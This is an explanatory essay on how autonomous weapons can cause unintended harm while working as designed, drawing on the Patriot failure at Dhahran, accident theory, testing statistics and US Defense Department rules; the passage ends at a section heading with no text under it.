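# Autonomous weapons that work as designed and still cause disaster: accidents in unforeseen situations and how they spread

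## What it means for a weapon to work as designed and still fail

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Its designers write its instructions in advance, based on design assumptions about which targets the weapon will meet, what other traffic will be nearby, how long it will run and what its users will want from it. When one of these assumptions is false, the weapon can follow its instructions exactly and still do serious harm.

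Suppose two states are close to war, and one sends an armed drone to patrol a disputed coast, programmed to find and destroy the other side's air-defence radars. An enemy crew switches on a radar, and the drone identifies it correctly, fires and hits it. Nothing has malfunctioned, and in wartime the radar would be a valid target. But the commander wanted a patrol without shooting, and the strike may have started the war. The case is adapted from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, in which the defence analyst Scharre (2016) observed that a commander who sends such a drone on patrol may be handing it the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of targets.

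### Levels of human control

Many writers on the subject take their definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use these weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that a person watches and can halt them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Engineers often describe the person as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that give the person no chance to step in.

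In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as a person decides what to attack. A "specific group" of targets must be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not every tank of a given model.

Scharre compares several weapons that could all carry the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM, an American missile, is semi-autonomous because it flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose position its crew already knows or suspects. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds over a wide area. Whoever launches it knows roughly where the radars may be, but not which one it will hit. A reusable drone could either radio each target to a controller for approval or attack without approval. If the sensor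 began to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, a Harpy could hit one wrong target, while a reusable drone that didn't need approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Scharre calls this a higher "damage potential".

The level of control depends on orders as well as engineering. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. According to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a person reportedly still makes the final call on each target, so its users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The article also describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered.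 A person selected the group, but the directive leaves open whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

The directive's current wording dates from January 2023. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a rapid update posed to American troops and their allies. He asked what would offset that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

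### Unintended engagements and failures

The Defense Department calls a wrong attack an "unintended engagement". The current directive defines this as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The 2012 edition mentioned only the intentions of human operators. Both definitions depend on what people intended, regardless of whether the weapon malfunctioned.

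The patrol drone's strike fits this definition a little loosely, since somebody did load a program that named radars as targets. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines an accident as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place nobody intended. That definition fits the strike better.

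Under the directive, a weapon fails whenever it cannot perform "as intended or designed", and the listed causes range from coding errors and jamming to unanticipated situations on the battlefield. In official American usage, a weapon can therefore fail even if no part is broken. Investigators often use a narrower definition. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that they typically say software has failed only when the code does not meet its performance requirements. By that standard, the Navy judged that the software aboard the USS John McCain had performed flawlessly before the ship hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

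"It worked as designed" can mean that the machine met its written specification, or that it achieved what its designers wanted. The patrol drone worked as designed only in the first sense. Only that sense can separate a malfunction from a bad assumption, because it compares the machine's behavior with the specification rather than with the designers' goals.

### Four causes of a wrong attack

A malfunction occurs when a part or program does not meet its specification, for example because a sensor freezes or a programmer has typed the wrong sign. Large systems are bound to contain such faults. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

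A specification can also be wrong for the situation, so that a program that follows it correctly does the wrong thing. The mismatch may exist from the start or arise after launch. For example, a Harpy could still be flying two and a half hours after launch, when the order that sent it no longer applies, and its crew may have no way to recall it. Experts whom UNIDIR convened in April 2016 included such changes of context in their chart of possible causes, along with civilian objects that a sensor may mistake for targets.

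Operators also make errors, such as sending a weapon to the wrong area, misreading a display, or approving a target with too little checking because the machine proposed it. Psychologists call this last tendency automation bias.

Finally, an enemy may manipulate the weapon. Hackers can alter its software, and transmitters can feed it false signals, which is known as spoofing. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy learns how the weapon reacts and sets up a situation that will trigger it. This requires no access to the weapon, which still follows its program but helps the enemy by doing so.

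Real accidents usually mix these causes, partly because safeguards overlap. A crew can catch a computer's mistake, and IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft) can catch the crew's, so a wrong attack usually happens only when more than one check fails. Designers also determine much of what operators later do. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. Years later, investigators may record the effects of a confusing screen as operator error. The causes also overlap by definition. The Defense Department requires its weapons to work against enemies who adapt, so an enemy's successful trick also exposes a gap in the specification or the testing.

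Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard, is a civilian example. The airspeed indicators froze in bad weather, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Within eleven seconds they realised that they had lost the indicators. The aircraft was flying normally, but they then misread its behaviour, made a series of errors and stalled it. Scharre attributes part of their confusion to poor displays and to automation whose workings they could not see. In a wartime case, a Patriot battery destroyed an RAF Tornado in 2003. The British inquiry blamed the computer's criteria for recognising missiles, a fault in the aircraft's IFF, the rules of engagement, and the crew's doctrine and training, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

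Neural networks make it harder to tell whether a system malfunctioned or worked as designed, because they learn from large sets of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Scharre describes a study in which such networks labelled images that look like static to a human as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. The labels were plainly wrong, but an investigator would not find that the network had broken a written rule for recognising an animal, because it had no such rule.

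### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar, computer and launchers work together to shoot down aircraft and missiles. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Scud ballistic missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a Patriot unit called Alpha Battery was protecting the air base. The battery launched no missiles. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. This was not an unintended engagement, since nobody attacked a wrong target, but it is an unusually good test of the phrase "worked as designed" because *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the computer's arithmetic.

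Once the radar detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer calculated a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next. It ignored everything outside that region. If the object appeared inside, the computer classified it as a Scud and could engage it. The computer calculated the gate's position from the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

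The Patriot's weak point was how it measured time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part. A tenth has no exact form in binary, much as a third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits. The conversion therefore cut off the end of the figure, losing about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The loss was always in the same direction, and Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that it grew in proportion to the time on the clock. Each hour of running added roughly 0.0034 seconds.

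The gate's displacement is this timing error multiplied by the speed of the target, which is why a fast missile made matters worse. GAO's auditors worked out the effect:

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

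Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told the auditors that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent or more. That point came after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100, and its radar was looking in the wrong place by about five times that margin. (The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that the auditors give for a Scud elsewhere, the last figure would be nearer 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

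The Patriot was designed to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Its engineers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. Four hours of running would shift the gate by about 9 metres for a target at twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions, left them on for days, and used them against missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

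The project office learned of the drift on February 11, two weeks before the attack, from Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for so long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16, but they did not use the data to calculate when a battery would stop working. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. Ding is harsher, writing that the specialists gave the fix no priority because they discounted the possibility that crews would run the computer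 for so long without a restart.

GAO's auditors called this a software problem, with good reason. A program whose clock drifts is defective no matter how fast its targets move. Programmers can work around the limits of a 24-bit register, and the Army's remedy was to change the code. The case for blaming a broken design assumption is about as good. The program ran as written, and the error would have stayed small in the short deployments against slower targets that its programmers had in mind. Ding leans toward this second explanation and blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

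Whether the program malfunctioned depends on its specification. It did if the specification required accurate time for as long as the power was on. If only a few hours of accuracy were required, the program met the specification, which did not suit the Gulf. The auditors reported that nobody expected the system to run continuously for long, but they cited no written limit, so either description is defensible. The choice matters in practice because a defect requires new code, while the first response to a broken assumption is to tell the crews to restart the machine.

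Every copy of the program shared the flaw, and the same drift had appeared in Israel two weeks earlier, but the harm at Dhahran ended with one missile. A larger fear is a flash war, a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. UNIDIR's experts listed flash war as a potential cause of failure in 2016, and nobody has yet recorded one. The case for expecting one therefore rests on investigations of individual shootdowns, nuclear false alarms that people caught in time, market crashes in which trading programs did react to one another, experiments on human supervisors, and models and wargames of crises that never took place.

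## Accident theory: how systems fail without a broken part

Long before autonomous weapons became a worry, safety researchers were arguing about whether some machines are bound to have disasters. They drew their cases mostly from reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, and they still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the technology, its operators, or the people who designed and bought it. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, though the most pessimistic one implies that no remedy is enough.

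### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling, in the definition UNIDIR takes from him, means that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between parts, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so there is usually time to deal with a problem before it spreads.

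His main example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It began when moisture from a leaking seal in the cooling system got into unrelated equipment, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Automatic safety devices stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps, but no water flowed because somebody had left a valve in the emergency line closed. A repair tag for another system covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. As the reactor overheated, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core still gave off heat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

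All this happened within 13 seconds of the first fault. The operators were in a control room with some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, through which a third of the water in the core escaped. Some of what they did in the meantime was wrong in hindsight. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

The plant did have a broken seal, valve and light. Perrow did not think these explained the accident. Each fault was minor, but faults in unrelated equipment combined within seconds into a state the operators could not understand. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

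Engineers usually protect a system by adding backups. Perrow thought that backups also add parts, hide what is going on and tempt people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it in cold weather in 1986 partly because a second O-ring, a kind of seal, backed up the first, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too.

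Backups can also fail together in a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. When an earthquake cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the backup generators started as planned. The same earthquake then sent waves of more than 40 feet over the plant's 30-foot flood walls, and the water knocked out 12 of the 13 generators.

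Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Tightly coupled systems need central command because nobody has time to confer, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including American air traffic control and the crews of two aircraft carriers. These organisations put safety first, paid attention to small problems and learned from them. They also let experienced front-line staff make decisions in a crisis, even if that meant bypassing a foolish rule. The researchers concluded that an organisation with such habits can avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable.

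Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the USS Thresher, it began SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years the Navy lost one more submarine, which had no SUBSAFE certificate.

Leveson and colleagues accept that these organisations were safe but dispute the reason. They point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it matters. Carrier crews can delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers observed them. If that is right, the studies covered well-run organisations with plenty of slack, so they provide little evidence about a weapon that has none.

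Scharre thinks it is effectively impossible to extend the standards of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, to every force and country that might use autonomous weapons. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. UNIDIR's paper raises a more basic problem, which is that operators' careful habits may not help much when a weapon works largely out of their sight.

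### Accidents in which every component works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further than Perrow by focusing on accidents that can happen without anything breaking. One of her examples in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) is a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting alone and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant, which was sensible for most faults. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the settings alone as programmed, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

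Leveson says much the same of the Ariane 5, a European rocket lost on its first flight, and of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. In both, each component met its requirements, and the error was in the design of the whole system. She therefore treats an accident as a failure to control how parts interact, and counts people and organisations as parts along with machines. Preventing an accident means finding the combinations that lead to a dangerous state and designing the system so that they cannot occur.

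Backups do little against errors of this kind, since a second copy of a wrong instruction is still wrong. When NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, not from the much simpler control software itself.

Leveson is also sceptical of investigators who look for a single cause. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed R, the letter for Rozo on the approach chart, but in the flight computer R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that all fit the facts, from a pilot in a hurry to the lack of an international standard for navigation data, so investigators who want somebody to blame can choose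 the pilot and look no further.

Leveson and her colleagues regard coupling as something engineers choose, within limits. They add that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. This is a drawback for weapons, because speed is one of the main reasons to automate them.

### Errors that begin with the contract

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding traces accidents further back, to how armed forces buy software. In the usual American sequence, known as the waterfall model, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and codes the program, and its users try it only near the end. This produces confusing controls (drones have crashed because buttons for different settings looked too much alike). Programmers also don't know how crews will really run the system, as at Dhahran, where crews ran theirs for long hours. When testers find a fault, it is often too late or too expensive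 to change the design.

For contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that writes software in short cycles with its users. In August 2021 its planning program began to falter under the load of the Kabul evacuation, for which the military directed 2,627 flights. Engineers made several repairs within 12 hours, using reports from users at the air operations centre. Ding concedes that this was a single mission.

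His other three cases are all American accidents. They are weak evidence of how much the waterfall model raises the risk, because most American military software came from the same process, including software that was never involved in an accident.

### Weighing the four accounts

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complex, tightly coupled systems have serious accidents however well people run them | Long, heavy use of such systems without a serious accident |
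| High reliability | Organisations with the right habits have few accidents, even with such systems | Equally frequent accidents in organisations with and without those habits |
| Inadequate control | Accidents depend on particular designs and continue even when every part meets its specification | Better parts alone preventing most accidents |
| Software development | Accidents trace back to early design decisions that users could have corrected | Software built closely with users failing just as often |

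Perrow's prediction fits the record poorly if it means that complex, tightly coupled industries should have the most accidents. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in that group, but Leveson and colleagues observe that no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and that airliners very rarely crash, while mining and oil refining, which his chart rates as simpler or more loosely coupled, have long been dangerous. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they failed, which would mean that the chart can't be used to test the theory.

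Scharre's more careful version of the claim is that such accidents may be unlikely but are inevitable over a long enough time. This is hard to refute because it is true of anything whose risk never falls to zero, including simple machines. It still matters in practice because small risks add up over many uses. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would make about 100 such attacks over a million encounters.

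The number may also be badly wrong. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

A single accident rarely shows which theory is right, because it tends to fit several. About an hour before the USS John McCain hit a tanker in 2017, its captain switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The crew lost track of who controlled which propeller, and the ship swung to port. A follower of Perrow can point to needless complexity in a crowded strait, and a high-reliability theorist can point to exhausted sailors with too little training.

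Ding also describes how the designers had earlier replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on such controls. Sailors regularly switched the screens off to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and when the Navy finally surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The captain had got used to the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automation. This counts against the high-reliability view that experienced people should be free to work around the rules.

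Ding best explains why the ship had such controls, though better training and more sleep might still have prevented the collision. The accounts conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest, since a weapon could be badly designed, badly understood and tightly coupled at once.

### Damage potential

The risk from a system depends on how much harm its failures could do as well as how often it fails. Scharre defines damage potential as the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead and targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to step in.

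His four anti-radar weapons, which could share one seeker (the sensor that finds the target), separate these factors.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Who picks the target | Wrong attacks possible before a person can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | The crew | 1 |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | The weapon | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Hours | A controller, one target at a time | 1 |
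| Autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The drone | As many as it has missiles |

The HARM and the Harpy can each hit only one wrong radar, but the Harpy is much more likely to find one because the HARM flies only a short time and has a narrow field of view. The Harpy's crew also cannot check beforehand whether its target is among houses.

The semi-autonomous drone can search as widely as the autonomous one, but after one mistaken attack its controller can refuse to approve another. In Perrow's terms, the approval step puts slack between one attack and the next. The autonomous drone has no such slack and could repeat the error over thousands of miles.

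A worked example, with invented numbers, gives a sense of scale. Suppose a drone attacks every 15 seconds and its supervisors need five minutes to notice a fault and stop it. Five minutes is 300 seconds, enough for 20 attacks. If the drone carries eight missiles, it can make only eight. If 50 drones have the same flaw and all go wrong together, the limit is 50 × 8, or 400 wrong attacks. In general:

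*wrong attacks ≤ number of units × the smaller of (delay ÷ time between attacks) and (missiles per unit)*

This is an upper bound. It assumes that every drone meets the conditions that trigger the flaw, finds enough targets and fires at the full rate, and that nobody who sees the first drone fail manages to warn the others. Because each drone is empty after two minutes, cutting the supervision delay from five minutes to three would not lower the total, but cutting it to one minute would halve the total to 200.

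### When errors are shared

The multiplication by 50 depends on the drones failing together. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The 50 drones then average 0.5 failures per day, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 drones fail on the same day is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If they all come from one flaw with one trigger, the chance is 1 in 100.

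Identical software makes the second case plausible. Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. All eight had the same software flaw, which testing had not revealed, and the crossing triggered it in each of them. Copies of a faulty program do not always fail at once, however. The Patriot's drifting clock was also a shared flaw, but it disabled only batteries that had run for many hours.

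People's mistakes are usually less uniform because people differ in experience, temperament and what they notice. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same error. This variation offers less protection when they all follow the same order, learn from the same manual or look at the same display. If 50 crews all trust the same wrong identification from one program, their approvals are no longer 50 separate checks. After the shootdowns of 2003, Army investigators found this kind of trust among Patriot crews.

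High-reliability organisations avoid errors partly by reducing the differences between people, according to UNIDIR's paper. Uniform drills prevent many individual mistakes, but if a drill is wrong, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

### The objection from military procedure

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues that common fears about these weapons overlook how armed forces use them. In *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), he examined several of these fears, including that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and judged that the problems they describe pose little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire. A weapon is one part of a larger process, in which testing, legal review, training, planning and rules of engagement all limit what it can do before anyone fires it.

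Lewis's main evidence comes from Afghanistan. Analysts studied several hundred incidents in which the NATO-led force had harmed civilians, and commanders changed their guidance, planning and training in response. For example, they placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs, and put more effort into learning what normal life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time. Lewis attributes this largely to making decisions during planning instead of during combat.

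The example partly supports him, since it suggests that procedures can reduce wrong attacks without changing the weapons. However, Lewis does not say how much such attacks fell or separate the effect of the new procedures from that of other changes in the war. The troops in Afghanistan could also still hold their fire when a plan turned out to be wrong. An autonomous weapon likewise moves decisions into the planning stage, but it removes that last chance to reconsider.

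The force also needed years of mistakes to learn from before it improved. One shortcoming in its written guidance remained through four versions before the analysts' work led to a correction. Commanders could learn this way because the harm came in many separate incidents, whereas fifty drones with a common flaw could do most of their damage in the first incident.

Lewis himself warns of some of these dangers: an autonomous weapon may be out of contact, there may be no operator to override it, existing tests suit predictable, rule-based systems better than learning ones, and crews may trust a system too much. Commanders may also cut contact on purpose. UNIDIR's paper gives the example of a commander who values radio silence and the surprise it allows more than the ability to shut a weapon down.

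Lewis and Ding also disagree about procurement. American programmes take an average of 91 months to go from the first analysis of requirements to a usable system. Lewis considers this slow, deliberate process a safeguard, while Ding sees a slow process that keeps users out until the end as a source of accidents. The Dhahran case supports Ding on this point, because the Army had a process for finding and correcting faults, and the corrected software still arrived a day late.

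The objection is strongest for procedures that do not depend on anyone noticing a fault. A commander who launches five drones instead of 50 cuts the limit in the worked example from 400 wrong attacks to 40, even if nobody realises anything is wrong. If the rule is instead that an operator must watch the drones and stop them, the limit falls only if the operator acts within two minutes.

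## Testing before deployment and limits on use

To guard against a weapon's failures without relying on an alert operator, armed forces can test it before a war to find its faults and restrict where, when and against what it may operate, so that the faults they miss do less harm. Tests are good at showing that a weapon usually works but much worse at showing that it almost never fails. A very low failure rate matters more when the weapon will encounter thousands of friendly aircraft in a single war.

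### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers present a weapon with *n* friendly aircraft and it correctly holds its fire every time. Let *p* be its true chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter. If the trials are independent, a weapon with that failure rate gets through all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any *p* for which this probability is below 5 percent. The largest *p* that remains is the 95 percent upper bound, and for large *n* it comes from

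*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the trials leave open |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,333 |
| 123,000 | about 1 in 41,000 |

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If every sortie passed a weapon that attacked one friendly aircraft in 41,000, the weapon would average one such attack in a war of that size. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, testers need about 123,000 trials without a mistake, or about 195,000 if there is a single failure. A short test programme proves very little, because even a weapon that attacks one friendly aircraft in 1,000 would get through 100 trials without a mistake about nine times in ten.

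Running 123,000 trials at 100 encounters a day would take almost three and a half years, so testers would have to simulate most of them. A simulation contains only what its developers thought to include, and they may share the weapon designers' assumptions. Engineers who expected Patriot crews to move every few hours would probably have simulated them doing so.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the war. Running the same simulated flight a thousand times through a program that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Making the trials resemble the war is harder. Suppose 1 percent of wartime encounters are of a kind that never came up in testing, and the weapon gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate in the war is then at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, no matter how many trials it passed.

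### Situations that testers miss

Testers cannot try every situation because the number of possible combinations of conditions grows too fast. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a friendly ship nearby, make more than a million combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has "too many possible states and combination of states" for exhaustive testing. He adds that such systems may still be predictable under most conditions. However, their users cannot tell exactly which conditions are safe.

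Careful work on the code helps, up to a point. According to Scharre, NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but this took teams of engineers, and the program had only about 500,000 lines. He considers the same process unworkable for programs with many millions of lines. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would not show that the specification suits the war in which the weapon is used.

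The computers on a group of F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Testers had missed this combination of aircraft and location, even though everyone knew about the date line. More flights over the continental United States would have added to the clean record without revealing the flaw. Scharre writes that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft, but his source is a retired general's remarks on CNN in February 2007, not an accident investigation, so the details deserve some caution. The shutdown was a malfunction by any ordinary standard, since no sensible designer would have intended it.

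Tests find such problems when they happen to include the right combination. During a US Navy trial off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and a rival company's boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. That August, Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Neither accident involved an attack on a target, but both fit Leveson's point that the danger often lies in how parts interact.

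### Target recognition and distribution shift

Neural networks make testing harder because nobody writes down the conditions on which their answers depend. A network that learns to recognise tanks from photographs uses whatever features separated the tanks from everything else in those photographs, which may include the season, the camera angle or the background. If testers draw their images from the same collection, the network will score well because the same features are present. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use.

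In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that did poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. Its developers had trained it to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When they gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported about 90 percent confidence. The overconfidence may matter more than the errors, because a weapon that reported low confidence could hold its fire or call an operator.

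WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that academic researchers published in 2021, includes a more careful measurement. The researchers trained a network on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 to sort buildings and land into 62 categories, then tested it on images from 2016 onward. In the region of the world where it did worst, it classified 32 percent of the images correctly. A comparison network whose training had included some of the later images scored 49 percent in its own worst region. This comparison separates the effect of the change over time from the difficulty of the later images. Neither network was trained to identify weapons, and much larger image models have appeared since, so the 17-point gap is not an estimate of how much accuracy a current weapon would lose. It does show that ordinary change over a few years can make a system less accurate, even when no enemy is trying to deceive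 it.

Enemy troops will try to fool a weapon's image-recognition network by repainting vehicles, building decoys or parking beside civilian trucks. Developers can retrain the network on new images, but the result is partly a new system, and it is unclear how many of the old trials still count. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists a related danger, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches its designers' goal only under the conditions of training. For instance, a drone might learn to pursue moving vehicles instead of enemy ones and still pass every test in which the only moving vehicles belong to the enemy.

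### What American rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests of hardware and software to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt. If the weapon changes after entering service, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

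Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with them must not select new targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews.

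The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, required number of trials, or maximum time or area of operation, so it can apply to very different weapons. A missile that flies for five minutes and a drone that searches for targets all day can both comply, as long as each does what its commander intends.

The 2023 version of the directive still governed the review process in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), although the president had by then ordered a revision for early September. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law. The bill calls for human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these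 technologies.

It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help with the statistical problem, because near misses are usually more common than accidents and can reveal a rare fault sooner.

The draft relies on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks American weapons under realistic conditions independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A smaller office can still review a manufacturer's test results, but it will have more trouble designing and running trials that the manufacturer did not think of, which are the most likely to expose a false design assumption.

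### Why limits help against unknown faults

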